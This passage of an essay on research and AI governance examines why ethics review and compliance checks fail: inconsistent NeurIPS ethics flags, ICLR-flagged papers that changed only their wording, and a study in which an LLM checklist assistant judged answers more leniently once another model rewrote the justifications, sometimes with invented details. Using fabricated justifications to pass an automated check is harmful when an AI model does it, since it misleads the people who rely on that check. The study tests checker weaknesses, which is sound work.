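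Finding the papers with ethical problems was much harder. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, and in 97% of these cases only one reviewer had flagged the paper. NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. For about a third of the flagged papers that had two ethics reviews, both ethics reviewers found no ethical problem. A paper with a real problem therefore had a good chance of going unflagged, and some authors might have to answer baseless complaints.

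The effect of a check can also disappear along with the checker's power. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, followed papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged and that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. They found 446 that later appeared elsewhere:

| Change after the flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| None that related to the concern | 217 |
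| Mainly to the wording | 153 |
| To the methods or procedures | 76 |

Only 17% of the papers had changed in substance. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions in the next version. The figure may make authors look worse than they were, because some flags were probably mistaken and the sample leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of the criticism. Still, 153 papers had new wording but essentially the same research, so a reader who compared only the ethics sections would have thought the process was working.

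Automated checks take less work but are easy to fool. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) offered NeurIPS authors a language model that compared their checklist answers with the paper. Over 70% of the 78 authors who answered a survey afterwards said they would revise their paper or answers. But the assistant judged the answers much more leniently when the researchers had another model rewrite the justifications, sometimes with invented details. The assistant ran on GPT-4, which is now old, but any checker given only the author's text has the same problem.

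Independent checking can prevent box-ticking, but only if the checkers can see the evidence behind the document and have the power to delay the work. They also need to start early. Nishi and colleagues suggest an ethics review before authors submit the full paper, while they can still change how they collect their data.

The new laws meet these conditions only in part. Many providers of high-risk systems in Europe will check their own compliance. California relies on penalties after the event. Illinois comes closest with its annual audits, but an audit that only confirms that a company followed its own framework could miss a hazard the framework left out.
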